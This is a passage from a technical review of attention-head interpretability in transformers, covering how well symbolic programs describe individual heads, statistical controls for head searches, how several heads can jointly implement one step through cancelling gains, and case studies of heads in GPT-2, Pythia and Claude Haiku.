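The best programs clearly beat the random and uniform baselines in every model. BERT, the fourth model, was the hardest to fit, and most of its heads scored low. (An appendix gives lower best-program means of 0.61 for GPT-2 and 0.67 for TinyLlama, and describes Llama-3B's scores as generally moderate, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

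Hayes and colleagues interpret the last column as a sign that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. That is plausible, but it also means that the program synthesized for a head was rarely the best available description of it. They also suggest that larger models fit better because each head has a narrower role. Another possible reason is that, as the table shows, each GPT-2 head was matched to the best of 144 programs and each TinyLlama head to the best of 704, and the best of a larger set tends to score higher. Without this selection, the score instead falls from 0.46 for GPT-2 to 0.28 for TinyLlama.

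They also tested the programs inside the models by replacing the attention matrices of some heads with the programs' predictions, starting with the best-fitting heads, and measuring perplexity (prediction error). In the best case, replacing 25% of the heads increased perplexity by 16%. Replacing only 5% of heads with a simple positional baseline increased TinyLlama's perplexity by more than 1000%. Programs with a higher IoU raised perplexity less when they replaced a head, with a rank correlation stronger than 0.9 in every model.

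The second test used six multiple-choice benchmarks: HellaSwag, PIQA, SciQ, ARC-Easy, Social IQA and COPA. Hayes and colleagues could replace 30–40% of the heads without a significant drop in accuracy. With 200 questions per benchmark, though, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the test could miss a moderate loss.

As a control, they gave heads programs of the wrong category. With a quarter of its heads replaced this way, TinyLlama answered 25.5% of questions correctly on both SciQ and ARC-Easy, about the same as guessing. The choice of program therefore matters, but the control is less informative about why. The heads that are easiest to replace are largely attention sinks, which are normally idle. A program that makes an idle head attend to the text adds content that the head would otherwise keep out, so the drop in accuracy may show only that these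 heads need to stay idle.

Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many of their high-scoring programs are not very complex. Some models answered more questions correctly after a few replacements, which the researchers think may resemble the effect of pruning (removing heads altogether). They attribute most of the loss at high replacement levels to the substantial fraction of heads that stayed below an IoU of 0.6.

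Their conclusion that the programs almost completely capture what 30–40% of the heads do is broader than the replacement test supports, because the test changes only the attention pattern. Each head's OV circuit stays neural and still determines what the head moves. At most, the test shows that a program can stand in for a head's QK circuit on these texts. Of the four claims about what a head does, this is evidence for the pattern claim, but not yet for the content or exclusivity claims.

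### How far token identity predicts attention

A program that says "verbs attend to their subjects" might fit a head well simply because the head tends to attend from certain words to certain other words. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, developed a baseline that tests for this. For each head, they went through a large body of text and measured how much attention one token, such as "was", pays on average to another, such as "October". The averages form a table $W$, which they call a mean field. To predict attention in a new text, they look up the tokens that are present and rescale the entries to sum to 1:

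$$\hat A_{st} = \frac{n_t\, W_{st}}{\sum_{t'} n_{t'}\, W_{st'}}$$

Here $s$ is the attending token, $t$ is a token it could attend to, and $n_t$ is the number of times $t$ has occurred so far. The prediction doesn't use word order, so it can't express the induction rule, which depends on order.

Adler and colleagues then replaced the output of every head with a prediction that combined this attention with each token's average value vector. Unlike the replacement in the previous experiment, this one changes both where a head attends and what it moves. They measured how much the model's loss increased on four kinds of prompt:

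| Prompt | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated random tokens (induction) | +9.19 | +14.01 |
| Five worked examples of a task | +9.90 | +18.02 |
| Ordinary text | +2.36 | +2.36 |
| Random tokens without repetition | −0.82 | +2.00 |

The first two rows show that token identity is far from enough when the answer depends on earlier context. The last row is a control, since the next token is unpredictable and context should not help. The replacement still raised Gemma-2-2B's loss by 2.00, almost as much as on ordinary text. Random sequences contain pairs of tokens that rarely occur together, and the table's averages are unreliable for those pairs, so a large increase doesn't always mean the model was using the context.

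In three Pythia models with between 160 million and 12 billion parameters, replacing the heads' outputs with the table's for the 1,000 most frequent tokens (about 65% of the text) barely hurt performance up to about training step 100, although the models had already improved a great deal by then. The replacement began to hurt performance after step 128, and the effect grew sharply through steps 1,000 to 2,000, when induction heads form. A fit between a head and a program early in training is therefore likely to reflect token statistics.

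Adler and colleagues also tested whether the details of the table mattered by using it to predict how the average vector for each token changes from layer to layer. In GPT-2, the predictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.907 with the real vectors. Giving every attending token the same row lowered this to 0.786, spreading attention evenly lowered it to 0.776, and shuffling the rows between tokens lowered it to 0.672. The table therefore contains information about particular tokens, but a researcher who saw only the 0.776 might have thought uniform attention was a good model of GPT-2.

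The same method ranks heads by how far their average output departs from the table's prediction. Three induction heads, with induction scores of 0.90 or more, are among the top 20 of GPT-2's 144 heads. But most of the highest-ranked heads move information about position and have induction scores of zero.

Previous-token heads rank near the bottom even though the table predicts their attention badly in any one text. These heads put nearly all their weight on one position, while the table spreads it over several. The errors cancel because the ranking averages a head's outputs over many texts before comparing them with the prediction. A researcher who discarded low-ranked heads because token statistics seemed to explain them would lose the previous-token heads, which form the first half of the induction circuit. To find out whether token identity explains a head's attention, she has to compare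 the table with the real pattern text by text, using the same score that she uses for her program.

### Controls for a head search

A program needs to score higher than several simple baselines on the same texts. Hayes and colleagues compared IoU scores against three baselines: attention to a random token in each row, attention to one random column, and uniform attention. For a model with many attention sinks, the most important baseline to add is a program that always attends to the first token. If that program scores 0.78, one that scores 0.80 has explained very little. The token-pair table is harder to beat because it can fit a head closely without representing any rule.

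Another way to deal with sinks is to leave out the first column and rescale the rest, but this can exaggerate tiny weights. A head with weights (0.98, 0.02, 0) would become (1, 0) and appear to match perfectly. Researchers who rescale should also report how much weight was left.

A wrong-program control should resemble the real program in everything except the rule. One way to build it is to score the pattern the program predicts for one text against the head's attention on another text of the same length. This keeps the number of selected positions and any general preference for early or recent tokens. The mismatched patterns will score about as well as the right ones if the head is a sink or always attends a fixed distance back, but should score much worse if the head follows a rule about the tokens.

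Held-out text is necessary whenever the researcher has chosen anything by looking at scores, including the head. She can pick the best head or program on one set of texts and report its score on another. The second set should include a different kind of writing, since a program that fits attention on simple stories may fail on news or code. (A head may also respond to a feature that many different tokens share, which a program written over tokens will miss.)

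The search itself raises the best score. Suppose a head that has nothing to do with the program has a 1% chance of passing the threshold. If the heads were independent, the chance that at least one of $H$ such heads would pass is

$$1 - 0.99^H$$

This is 76% for the 144 heads of GPT-2 and 99.9% for the 672 heads of Llama-3B. Choosing among programs as well makes the problem worse, since trying 144 programs on each of 144 heads takes 20,736 comparisons.

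Heads are not independent, so it is better to measure the effect of the search than to calculate it. The researcher runs the entire search with mismatched patterns, records the best score of any head, and repeats this a few hundred times with different mismatches. If the best score from the real search is higher than 95% of these scores, the match is unlikely to come from the search alone. If it isn't, she has no evidence that any single head follows the program, even if the top-scoring head looks convincing in a plot.

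## Why an attention layer need not give each step its own head

A search for a single head that performs a step can fail even when the layer carries out the step perfectly, because later layers receive only the sum of the heads' outputs. An algorithm therefore constrains that sum, not any one head.

### The attention of a whole layer

Suppose a step has to bring one feature from earlier positions to position $i$. The feature lies along a direction $r$ in the residual stream, and position $j$ holds an amount $f_j$ of it. A later layer reads the result along another direction, $w$. If $W_{OV}^h$ stands for $W_O^h W_V^h$, the OV circuit of head $h$, then the later layer receives

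$$\sum_j f_j\, E_{ij} \qquad \text{with} \qquad E_{ij} = \sum_h A^h_{ij}\,\bigl(w^\top W_{OV}^h\, r\bigr)$$

The number in brackets is the head's gain for this feature, or how much it writes along $w$ for each unit of $r$ it reads. Gains can be negative. $E$ is the layer's effective attention for the feature. The formula treats the normalisation step between layers as a fixed rescaling. A program's prediction that position $i$ reads from position $j$ is a prediction about $E$, and any combination of patterns and gains that adds up to $E$ works equally well for later layers.

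Take two earlier tokens. Head 1 attends to them with weights (0.7, 0.3) and has a gain of 2. Head 2 attends with weights (0.4, 0.6) and has a gain of −1. The layer's effective attention is

$$2\,(0.7,\ 0.3) - (0.4,\ 0.6) = (1,\ 0)$$

The layer selects the first token and ignores the second, as a symbolic lookup would. Both heads give the second token some weight, but their contributions from that token cancel. Together, the two heads perform the lookup exactly, while a single softmax head can only approximate it.

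Scoring each head separately would miss this. Compared with a program that selects the first token, head 1 has an IoU of 0.54, while head 2 has an IoU of 0.25 and puts its largest weight on the wrong token. Removing heads one at a time can also mislead. Without head 2, the effective attention is (1.4, 0.6), which still favours the first token, so head 2 may look dispensable. Without head 1, it is (−0.4, −0.6), so both tokens get negative weight.

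These numbers aren't special. If head 1 puts $p$ on the first token and head 2 puts $q$ on it, the gains

$$g_1 = \frac{1-q}{p-q} \qquad g_2 = -\frac{1-p}{p-q}$$

give (1, 0) whenever $p$ and $q$ differ. The gains grow as the patterns become more alike, though. With $p = 0.51$ and $q = 0.50$, they are 50 and −49.

Making the cancellation work on every text is much harder, because the gains come from fixed weights while the patterns change with the input. With gains of 2 and −1, head 2's stray weight must always be twice head 1's. If head 1 sharpens to (0.8, 0.2) on another text and head 2 stays the same, the layer's effective attention becomes (1.2, −0.2). Gains that produce the predicted pattern on one text are therefore very weak evidence unless they also work on new texts.

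Effective attention also differs from feature to feature, so a layer has no single effective attention pattern. If the same two heads have gains of 0 and 1 for some other feature, the layer moves that feature with weights (0.4, 0.6) while selecting the first token for the original feature.

### Different weights with the same output

Even a complete description of what a layer computes leaves its weights partly undetermined. Some of this freedom lies inside a single head. For any invertible matrices $M$ and $N$, the replacements

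$$W_Q \to M W_Q \qquad W_K \to (M^{-1})^\top W_K \qquad W_V \to N W_V \qquad W_O \to W_O N^{-1}$$

leave $W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_O W_V$ as they were. The head's attention pattern and output don't change either, so this freedom can't explain a failed match. It does mean that a single entry of a query, key or value vector has no meaning of its own.

Rotary position encoding, which many language models use to give attention information about distance, removes most of this freedom from the queries and keys. It groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The score then becomes $q_i^\top R_{j-i}\, k_j$, where $R_{j-i}$ is the rotation for the distance between the two tokens. $M$ now leaves the scores unchanged only if it commutes with these rotations, so it can only rotate and rescale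 within each pair. For a head with 64 dimensions, the number of free parameters falls from 4,096 to 64. Each pair in a rotary model can therefore be identified by its speed of rotation. The encoding doesn't change the values and outputs, so they keep their full freedom.

The freedom between heads matters more for matching. Suppose two heads have the same pattern $A$ on every input. Their joint output depends only on $W_{OV}^1 + W_{OV}^2$, so for any matrix $D$ the layer computes the same thing after

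$$W_{OV}^1 \to W_{OV}^1 + D \qquad W_{OV}^2 \to W_{OV}^2 - D$$

as long as both results stay within the rank that a head can have. One model might split a gain of 1 as 0.9 and 0.1, and another as 0.5 and 0.5. Removing the first head would then destroy 90% of the step in one model and 50% in the other, although the two models compute exactly the same function. If the patterns only resemble each other, the change alters the output at position $i$ by $D\sum_j (A^1_{ij} - A^2_{ij})\,x_j$, which is small when the patterns are close.

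One might hope that weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, would settle the split. In the simplest case it doesn't. Let a head pass a feature through one input weight $v$ and one output weight $o$, so that its gain is $g = ov$. The cheapest way to get this gain costs

$$o^2 + v^2 = 2\,|g|$$

Weight decay then penalizes gains of 0.9 and 0.1 exactly as much as 0.5 and 0.5, or 1 and 0. It penalizes the opposed gains 2 and −1 three times as much, so it discourages cancellation. But a sharper attention pattern needs larger query and key weights, which weight decay also penalizes, so two heads with blurred patterns may have a smaller total penalty than one head with a sharp pattern.

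### Heads that work against each other

Some computations need opposed heads. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on sequences from a small random process with three hidden states. At each step the process moves from its current state to each of the other two with probability $x$, and emits a token that gives partial information about the state. The best possible predictor updates its belief about the current state after every token. An attention layer can only add up separate corrections, one for each earlier token, so it can't update the belief step by step.

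The mathematics of the process determines how large these corrections should be. A token $n$ places back deserves a weight proportional to

$$\zeta^n \qquad \text{where} \quad \zeta = 1 - 3x$$

which is an eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities. With $x = 0.15$, the weights shrink as 0.55, 0.30, 0.17 and so on. The trained head's pattern followed this curve closely and hardly depended on which tokens the text contained. Here one head really does match a predicted step.

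When $x$ is above 1/3, $\zeta$ is negative. With $x = 0.5$, the process never stays in the same state, so evidence for a state one step ago counts against that state now, and the weights run −0.5, 0.25, −0.125. An attention weight can't be negative, and a token's value vector doesn't change sign with its distance from the token attending to it. Piotrowski and colleagues found that a model with one head learned an incomplete representation and made worse predictions, while a model with two heads converged to the predicted solution. In the idealised version, one head attends to tokens at even distances and the other to tokens at odd distances, and they write in opposite directions, so the alternating weights appear only in the sum of their outputs.

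Piotrowski and colleagues note that the detailed correspondence between theory and weights breaks down when the first layer has many heads. This is expected given the freedoms above, since more heads allow more ways of reaching the same total. Their models were small and attended almost entirely by position, which limits how much the result shows about language.

Opposed heads also appear where a single head could do a passable job. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, gave a one-layer attention model prompts of $L$ example pairs $(x_\ell, y_\ell)$ followed by a new input $x_q$. In each prompt, $y$ was a hidden linear function of $x$ plus noise, and the model had to predict the $y$ for $x_q$. Whatever the random starting weights, training produced heads of a very simple form. Head $h$ scores each example by $\omega_h\, x_\ell \cdot x_q$ and copies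 its $y_\ell$ with gain $\mu_h$:

$$\hat y = \sum_h \mu_h \sum_\ell \text{softmax}_\ell\bigl(\omega_h\, x_\ell \cdot x_q\bigr)\, y_\ell$$

With two heads, $\omega$ and $\mu$ were both positive in one head and both negative in the other. The two values of $\omega$ were nearly equal in size, and the gains added up to about zero.

A short calculation shows what such a pair computes. Let $s_\ell = x_\ell \cdot x_q$, with average $\bar s$ over the examples. When $\omega$ is small, the positive head gives example $\ell$ a weight of about $\frac{1}{L}\bigl(1 + \omega(s_\ell - \bar s)\bigr)$, and the negative head gives it the same with a minus sign before $\omega$. Subtracting one from the other removes the uniform part:

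$$\hat y \approx \frac{2\mu\omega}{L} \sum_\ell (s_\ell - \bar s)\, y_\ell$$

This is the prediction after one step of gradient descent on the examples, starting from zero and with the average subtracted. He, Pan and colleagues call this method debiased gradient descent and show that it outperforms anything their single-head model learned.

Neither head looks like gradient descent on its own. If two examples have scores of 0.1 and −0.1, the positive head attends to them with weights of about (0.55, 0.45) and the negative head with (0.45, 0.55). Both would score well against a program that attends evenly to everything. But with gains of 5 and −5, their effective attention is about (0.5, −0.5), which is a clear comparison between the two examples. As $\omega$ gets smaller and the gains get larger, the heads get even closer to uniform attention while the layer's prediction stays the same.

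### Independent computations in shared heads

He, Pan and colleagues also gave the model several regression tasks at once by giving each example several $y$ values. When there were more heads than tasks, the model learned separate patterns for separate tasks. When there were more tasks than heads, but fewer than twice as many, individual heads handled several tasks at the same time. They contrast this with earlier theoretical work in which each head learned one task, using as many heads as tasks and a specially chosen starting point. Whether heads specialize in separate tasks may therefore depend on having enough heads, and perhaps on how training begins.

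Attention heads don't have to divide their work by variable, even when the model stores the variables separately. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* tests this on transformers trained on factored sequence processes, in which several hidden factors each follow their own rule and accurate prediction requires a separate belief update for each factor. The models represent the factors in orthogonal subspaces of the residual stream, and theory specifies the correct update for each one.

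Simple numbers show why. Suppose factor P needs effective attention of (0.8, 0.2) over two earlier tokens, and factor Q needs (0.4, 0.6). The layer has two heads, with patterns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5). These combinations give both factors exactly what they need:

$$1.5\,(0.7,\ 0.3) - 0.5\,(0.5,\ 0.5) = (0.8,\ 0.2)$$
$$-0.5\,(0.7,\ 0.3) + 1.5\,(0.5,\ 0.5) = (0.4,\ 0.6)$$

Each head writes to both subspaces, with different gains. Storing the factors in orthogonal subspaces keeps them from interfering with each other, but one OV circuit can still write to two of those subspaces.

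The study reports three arrangements in trained models. A head may specialise in one factor, several heads may combine to update one factor, or one head may contribute to several. Which arrangement appears depends on the generator's spectrum (the eigenvalues of the process that produces the data), the number of heads available, and the course of training. Only the abstract is public, and it gives no thresholds for any of these.

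The earlier results suggest why the first two matter. Two factors with the same eigenvalue need the same pattern of decay with distance, so one head can serve both. Different eigenvalues need different patterns, and a negative eigenvalue needs two heads by itself. When the factors need more patterns than there are heads, some heads must be shared.

The study introduces *effective subspace attention*, a scalar that combines the heads' attention patterns with what their OV circuits write to a factor's subspace. It recovers the update to each factor even when the individual patterns are unreadable. The abstract defines it only in words. It is related to $E$, but the two may not be interchangeable. $E$ uses one direction for reading and one for writing, so each head has a single gain. Between two subspaces, each head has a matrix of gains, which can be reduced to one number in several ways. Some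 of these, such as taking the matrix's norm, discard the sign that cancellation depends on.

### What balanced brackets leave open

All the examples so far involve several heads, but Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, showed that a task can leave attention undetermined even in a layer with one head. They studied models that predict the next bracket in strings of balanced brackets with $k$ types and a maximum nesting depth $D$. The expected algorithm is a stack, with each position attending to the last unmatched opening bracket, because that bracket determines which closing bracket may come next.

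Their first theorem gives a condition that a two-layer transformer must meet when its first layer outputs only the type and depth of each bracket. For any opening bracket and its closing partner, every closing bracket that attends to the pair must divide its attention between the two in the same ratio. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition.

The reason is that a completed pair has no bearing on what comes next, so its two contributions must cancel. If the ratio is fixed, the value vectors can do this. The closing bracket's value points the opposite way from the opening bracket's, with its length set to compensate for the ratio. If a pair left some remainder $u$, one could insert $\beta$ more copies of it into the text. After normalisation, the attention output would be

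$$\frac{v + \beta u}{\lVert v + \beta u \rVert}$$

where $v$ comes from the rest of the text. As $\beta$ grows, this approaches the direction of $u$, and the model loses track of the bracket it still has to close.

The stack pattern satisfies the condition, at least in the limit, but so does attending evenly to everything. Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention in both layers, a causal mask and a start marker can generate these strings at any length. The first layer counts brackets to find the depth. The second layer adds up value vectors that have a separate direction for each combination of type and depth. In "([]", the contributions of "[" and "]" cancel, leaving a sum that shows a round bracket is open at depth 1. The MLP then finds the deepest open bracket and predicts the matching closing bracket.

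A program that counts can handle several types of bracket if it keeps a separate count for each type at each depth. Its attention patterns would not distinguish it from a program for an unrelated counting task. The MLP searches for the right bracket, a step that attention performs in the stack program.

The theorem holds only under strict conditions. The balance condition is *necessary* for a model that minimises squared error at every length, if the normalisation has no stabilising constant and every bracket contributes to the attention output. It is *sufficient* for a particular construction, in which the first layer's encodings are linearly independent and the attention is followed by a six-layer MLP, which is deeper than the MLP in an ordinary transformer block. Still, when Wen and colleagues fixed the attention of real models to be uniform and trained the rest, accuracy exceeded 99%.

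A second theorem extends the condition to nearly optimal models. For texts of length $N$, the remainder from a completed pair can be at most of order $1/N$ relative to the other contributions. The theorem requires the loss to be below $\bigl(q(1-q)/k^2\bigr)^N \epsilon$ for texts longer than $8D$, where $k$ is the number of bracket types, $D$ is the depth limit, $q$ is the probability of opening another bracket, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. With $k = 2$, $D = 4$ and $q = 0.5$, this bound is less than $10^{-39}$ at the shortest length the theorem covers. Trained models don't come close to a loss this low, so the argument for them rests on experiments.

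In those experiments, two-layer models with one head per layer learned strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All of them predicted the final closing bracket with at least 97% accuracy, and most of their attention patterns did not look like a stack. Wen and colleagues compared the patterns of 40 models that differed only in their random starting weights, using the average squared difference between attention matrices on one text:

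| Models compared | Average difference between patterns |
|---|---|
| Standard, with position encoding | 2.20 |
| Standard, without position encoding | 2.27 |
| First layer restricted to type and depth | 0.24 |
| Randomly generated patterns | 2.85 |

The standard models' patterns differ from one another nearly as much as random ones do. But in the third row, where the researchers fixed what the first layer could pass on, training produced similar patterns, although the theorem allows great variety there too. So training doesn't necessarily reach all the solutions that are possible.

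These models weren't running an exact bracket algorithm either. Their accuracy on strings of 400 to 500 brackets was far from perfect, and models that violated the balance condition more were less accurate. A training penalty that reduced the violation improved accuracy on long strings. Some of the variety in the patterns may therefore come from models finding different approximations rather than different exact implementations of one algorithm.

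A third theorem concerns weights. If a random transformer is several times deeper and wider than a target transformer, then with high probability it can be turned into a close approximation of the target by setting some of its individual weights to zero. For any single weight matrix in the large model, one can therefore prune the model in two ways that leave that matrix identical in both versions but closely approximate two quite different transformers. One matrix alone isn't enough to determine which function the model computes. The theorem shows that such models can exist, but it leaves open how much a researcher could learn from all of a head's matrices together, or from one matrix in an ordinarily trained model.

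Readable attention patterns can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer model to copy its input. It reached over 90% accuracy, and its attention seemed to pick out closing brackets. That pattern has nothing to do with copying, which the model can do through the residual stream and the MLP.

A wider or deeper model can contain any of these solutions for brackets and leave its extra parts idle, so the set of possible solutions only grows with size. This does not show which of them training tends to produce. Wen and colleagues left the extension to several heads for future work and accept that readable patterns can emerge in practice.

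Evidence from another task suggests that models with quite different attention can use the same algorithm. Researchers had proposed two mechanisms, the Clock and the Pizza, for small transformers that learn to add numbers modulo a fixed number, and had linked the difference to whether the model's attention was uniform or learned. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* examines groups of neurons together instead of one by one, and concludes that both kinds of model use the same algorithm with equivalent representations.

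*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* compares separately trained copies of language models and finds that heads in the middle layers vary most between copies, while the residual stream is comparatively stable. This is consistent with training constraining the sum of the heads' outputs more than each head's individual output, but also with the copies learning somewhat different things in the middle layers. Weight decay made heads considerably more stable, so the amount of variation isn't a fixed property of transformers.

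### How much one head can carry

A step may also need several heads because one head is too small for it. A head's queries, keys and values have far fewer dimensions than the residual stream. In the smallest GPT-2, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and a head has 64, so a head's OV circuit can move at most 64 independent directions. If a step must copy information that varies in 100 directions, at least two heads must attend to the same place and each copy part of it. Because these heads share an attention pattern, OV weight can move between them without changing the output. A researcher who examined just one of these heads would find the right attention pattern but only some of the content.

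The limit on where a head can attend is less strict. The QK circuit also has a rank of at most $r$, the dimension of a head, so it can match at most $r$ pairs of query and key directions if the pairs must be perfectly independent. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) suggests that training may produce directions that are only nearly orthogonal. The head could then match more than $r$ pairs, with some interference between them. This is superposition inside one head, and it would make the head polysemantic rather than spread a step over several heads.

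There are also steps that one head can't perform whatever its size. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) cites an observation by Viswanathan that a single head followed by a linear classifier can't compute XOR, that is, decide whether two bits differ. The proof is short. Let a fixed final position attend to two positions that hold the bits $x_1$ and $x_2$. Write $e_k(x_k)$ for the exponentiated score of position $k$, and $u_k(x_k)$ for the classifier's reading of its value vector minus the decision threshold. The classifier answers "different" when

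$$\frac{e_1(x_1)\,u_1(x_1) + e_2(x_2)\,u_2(x_2)}{e_1(x_1) + e_2(x_2)} > 0$$

The denominator is always positive, so the sign depends only on the numerator, which has the form $F_1(x_1) + F_2(x_2)$. For XOR, $F_1(0)+F_2(1)$ and $F_1(1)+F_2(0)$ must both be positive, while $F_1(0)+F_2(0)$ and $F_1(1)+F_2(1)$ must not be. This is impossible because the first two add up to the same total as the last two.

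Two heads can easily compute whether two bits differ. Head 1 writes 1 if it finds a 1 to attend to, and 0 otherwise. Head 2 writes 1 if it finds a 0 to attend to, and 0 otherwise. Their outputs add up to 2 when the bits differ and to 1 when they are the same, so a threshold of 1.5 separates the cases. The layer compares the bits by summing the two outputs, not within either head.

The argument extends to longer inputs. Clearing the denominators from $H$ heads leaves a polynomial of degree $H$ in the bits. If a polynomial of degree $p$ replaces the linear classifier, the degree rises to $pH$. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in the 1960s that deciding whether $n$ bits contain an odd number of 1s takes degree $n$, so $pH$ must be at least $n$. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* gives the same bound on $pH$ for representations that have to support many tasks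 at once. A single head and a linear classifier can easily handle some of these tasks individually, so the difficulty comes from supporting them all together.

In a real transformer, the MLP after the attention can compute XOR from one head that copies both bits. The same paper notes that one head followed by a neural network can approximate almost any function, given enough dimensions or numerical precision. The bounds therefore require several heads for a step only when the result feeds directly into a linear operation, such as the one that computes the final prediction, or the next layer's queries in an attention-only model.

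### Toy models of attention superposition

Across all texts, a layer with $H$ heads also can't exactly produce more than $H$ linearly independent effective patterns, because the effective attention for every feature is a weighted sum of the same $H$ patterns. But a feature's effective attention only matters on texts that contain the feature. If most features are absent from most texts, the layer only has to get a few patterns right at a time, and some error is tolerable on the rare texts where too many features occur together.

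This is the idea behind attention superposition, the hypothesis that a layer holds more attention units than it has heads by spreading them over shared heads. An attention unit here means a single interpretable attention operation, such as "attend to the previous token". Later sections discuss whether language models do this. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) finds that most query and key components of its model have weight in every head, which it rates as weak evidence that they do.

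Researchers have built small models to show how a layer could split one step across several heads. In *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, Jermyn and colleagues describe a model that has to learn several rules of the form "if token A occurred earlier and the current token is B, predict C", where A is the same in every rule. One head writes the prediction, and a second head writes its negative unless the token it reads is A, so the two outputs cancel unless A is present. Neither head implements the complete rule alone, so a search for a single head that does would fail.

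The objection to this example is that the analyst expected the wrong steps. The two heads divide the work cleanly, with one producing a candidate answer and the other suppressing it. This looks more like an ordinary two-part algorithm, in which simple operations build a more complex one, than like one unit spread across two heads.

*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* uses a harder task. The model must compute a nonlinear function of several earlier tokens while the current token stays the same, so what the layer should copy from one token depends on other tokens that the head isn't attending to. A one-layer, attention-only model with two heads solves this OV-coherent task with perfect accuracy by using the fact that softmax weights must sum to 1. A head that gives token A a much higher attention score than token B will attend to B only if A is absent, so what it copies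 from B also carries the information that A is absent. The trained heads seem to implement nested conditions of this kind, and their outputs interfere to produce the right answer.

The same objection partly applies here too. "Read A if it is there, otherwise B" is a rule a person can write down and test, just as the two heads in the XOR example follow readable rules. No head in that example matches the step "compare the two bits", but each head perfectly matches one step if the analyst's program instead uses "look for a 1" and "look for a 0". On this view, the mismatch comes from how the analyst wrote the program and isn't evidence against treating the head as a unit.

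But rewriting the program won't always help. Nobody would write a step that attends with weights (0.7, 0.3), and in that example only the sum of the heads has a simple description. The disagreement is over which kind of case is typical. An analyst can test this by rewriting the steps to suit the heads and checking whether the new steps predict each head's attention on texts not used in the rewriting. If they do, the heads are sensible units. If every new text requires another exception, while a fixed weighted sum of the heads still matches the original program, the sum is the better unit.

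## Checking what a head does across ordinary text

A head can match a program perfectly on test prompts and still do something else most of the time. Suppose a head attends as the induction program predicts at all 1,000 positions in a text where the program applies, but also attends strongly at 9,000 positions where it doesn't. The head follows the program 100% of the time when the program applies, which is what test prompts measure. But the program applies at only 10% of the positions where the head is active, and the exclusivity claim depends on this second figure. Repeated random tokens can't be used to measure it, because they contain almost nothing except repetition.

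### Ways of looking at a head

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic built for studying heads on ordinary text. The researchers used it on heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's language models. They usually start with a head that has an extreme value on some metric, look at its attention in sampled texts, and then move to more detailed views as needed.

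| View | What the researcher sees | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns | Which tokens attend to which in sampled texts | Attention weights |
| Principal components | Whether the head's vectors fall into separate groups | Queries, keys and outputs |
| QK and OV attribution | Which features produce an attention score, and what the head moves | A learned set of features |
| Constructed inputs | How attention changes with the text | A running model |

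Anthropic's public code, *headvis*, samples texts from each tenth of a head's range of activity, so the researcher doesn't see only the strongest examples. It also leaves out the first position when it ranks texts, so attention sinks don't dominate the list. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced ready-made pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, so a researcher can often look at a head without running anything.

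Attribution needs some explanation. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, described a way to explain attention patterns by pairs of features. If the residual stream at position $i$ is roughly a sum of feature directions $d_a$ with strengths $f_a(i)$, the attention score (before scaling) splits into one term per pair:

$$q_i \cdot k_j \approx \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; (W_Q d_a)\cdot(W_K d_b)$$

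The largest terms show which feature at the attending token matched which feature at the attended one. OV attribution does the same for the head's output. Neither explains the part of the residual stream that the features do not capture. QK attribution also covers only one pair of positions at a time, while softmax makes each weight depend on the scores of all the others. Luger and colleagues acknowledge that this method would miss a rule such as "attend to A if it is there, otherwise to B."

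### An induction head that matches sounds

Luger and colleagues looked for induction heads by computing the induction score on ordinary text. Induction heads in early layers often copied literally, but those in middle layers followed looser versions of the rule, which the score doesn't track because it only compares tokens.

In a poem, one of these heads attended from the word "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The token-level program predicts no match here because "gleam" had not occurred before. QK attribution traced this attention to a match between a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line and a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. OV attribution showed ordinary copying, in which the head raised the score of another line break.

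The head therefore runs the induction program with one variable changed:

```
prev_sound = aggregate(prev, sounds)
match      = select(prev_sound, sounds, ==)
output     = aggregate(match, tokens)
```

A low induction score would be misleading here, because the head fits the algorithm but the researcher chose the wrong variable. Other heads matched opposites, family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", corresponding items in two lists, or words across languages.

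Attribution explains why the head attended from "gleam" to that line break, but one example can't show that the head does the same for other rhymes or that it matches only rhymes. To find out, a researcher would have to score the revised program on many poems.

### A head with three unrelated jobs

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of fixed width. One of the heads involved attends from each line break to the previous one and, with help from character-counting heads in the layer before, computes the width of the line. When Luger and colleagues looked at the same head on ordinary text, its attention patterns showed two more jobs:

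- The tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so "1776" becomes "1" and "776". The head attends from "776" to "1".
- The tokenizer also splits long words, so "interpretability" becomes "interpret" and "ability". The head attends from the later part to the earlier one.

They then took the token pairs that produced the largest outputs and plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs for those pairs using principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The jobs formed separate groups in all three plots. This suggests that the jobs are distinct in the head's computation as well as to a human reader.

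A plot of this kind can mislead because directions with a lot of variation need not affect attention. If the keys differ mainly along a direction $u$ at right angles to every query $q$, then

$$q \cdot (k + cu) = q \cdot k$$

for any amount $c$. The plot would show groups that make no difference to where the head attends. The reverse can also happen, with jobs that separate only in dimensions the plot leaves out. Luger and colleagues use the plots to form hypotheses, and rest their case on the combination of clear groups and readable patterns. They found few examples outside the three jobs. A stronger test, which they leave to future work, would build three heads that each do one job and check that together they reproduce the original head's output.

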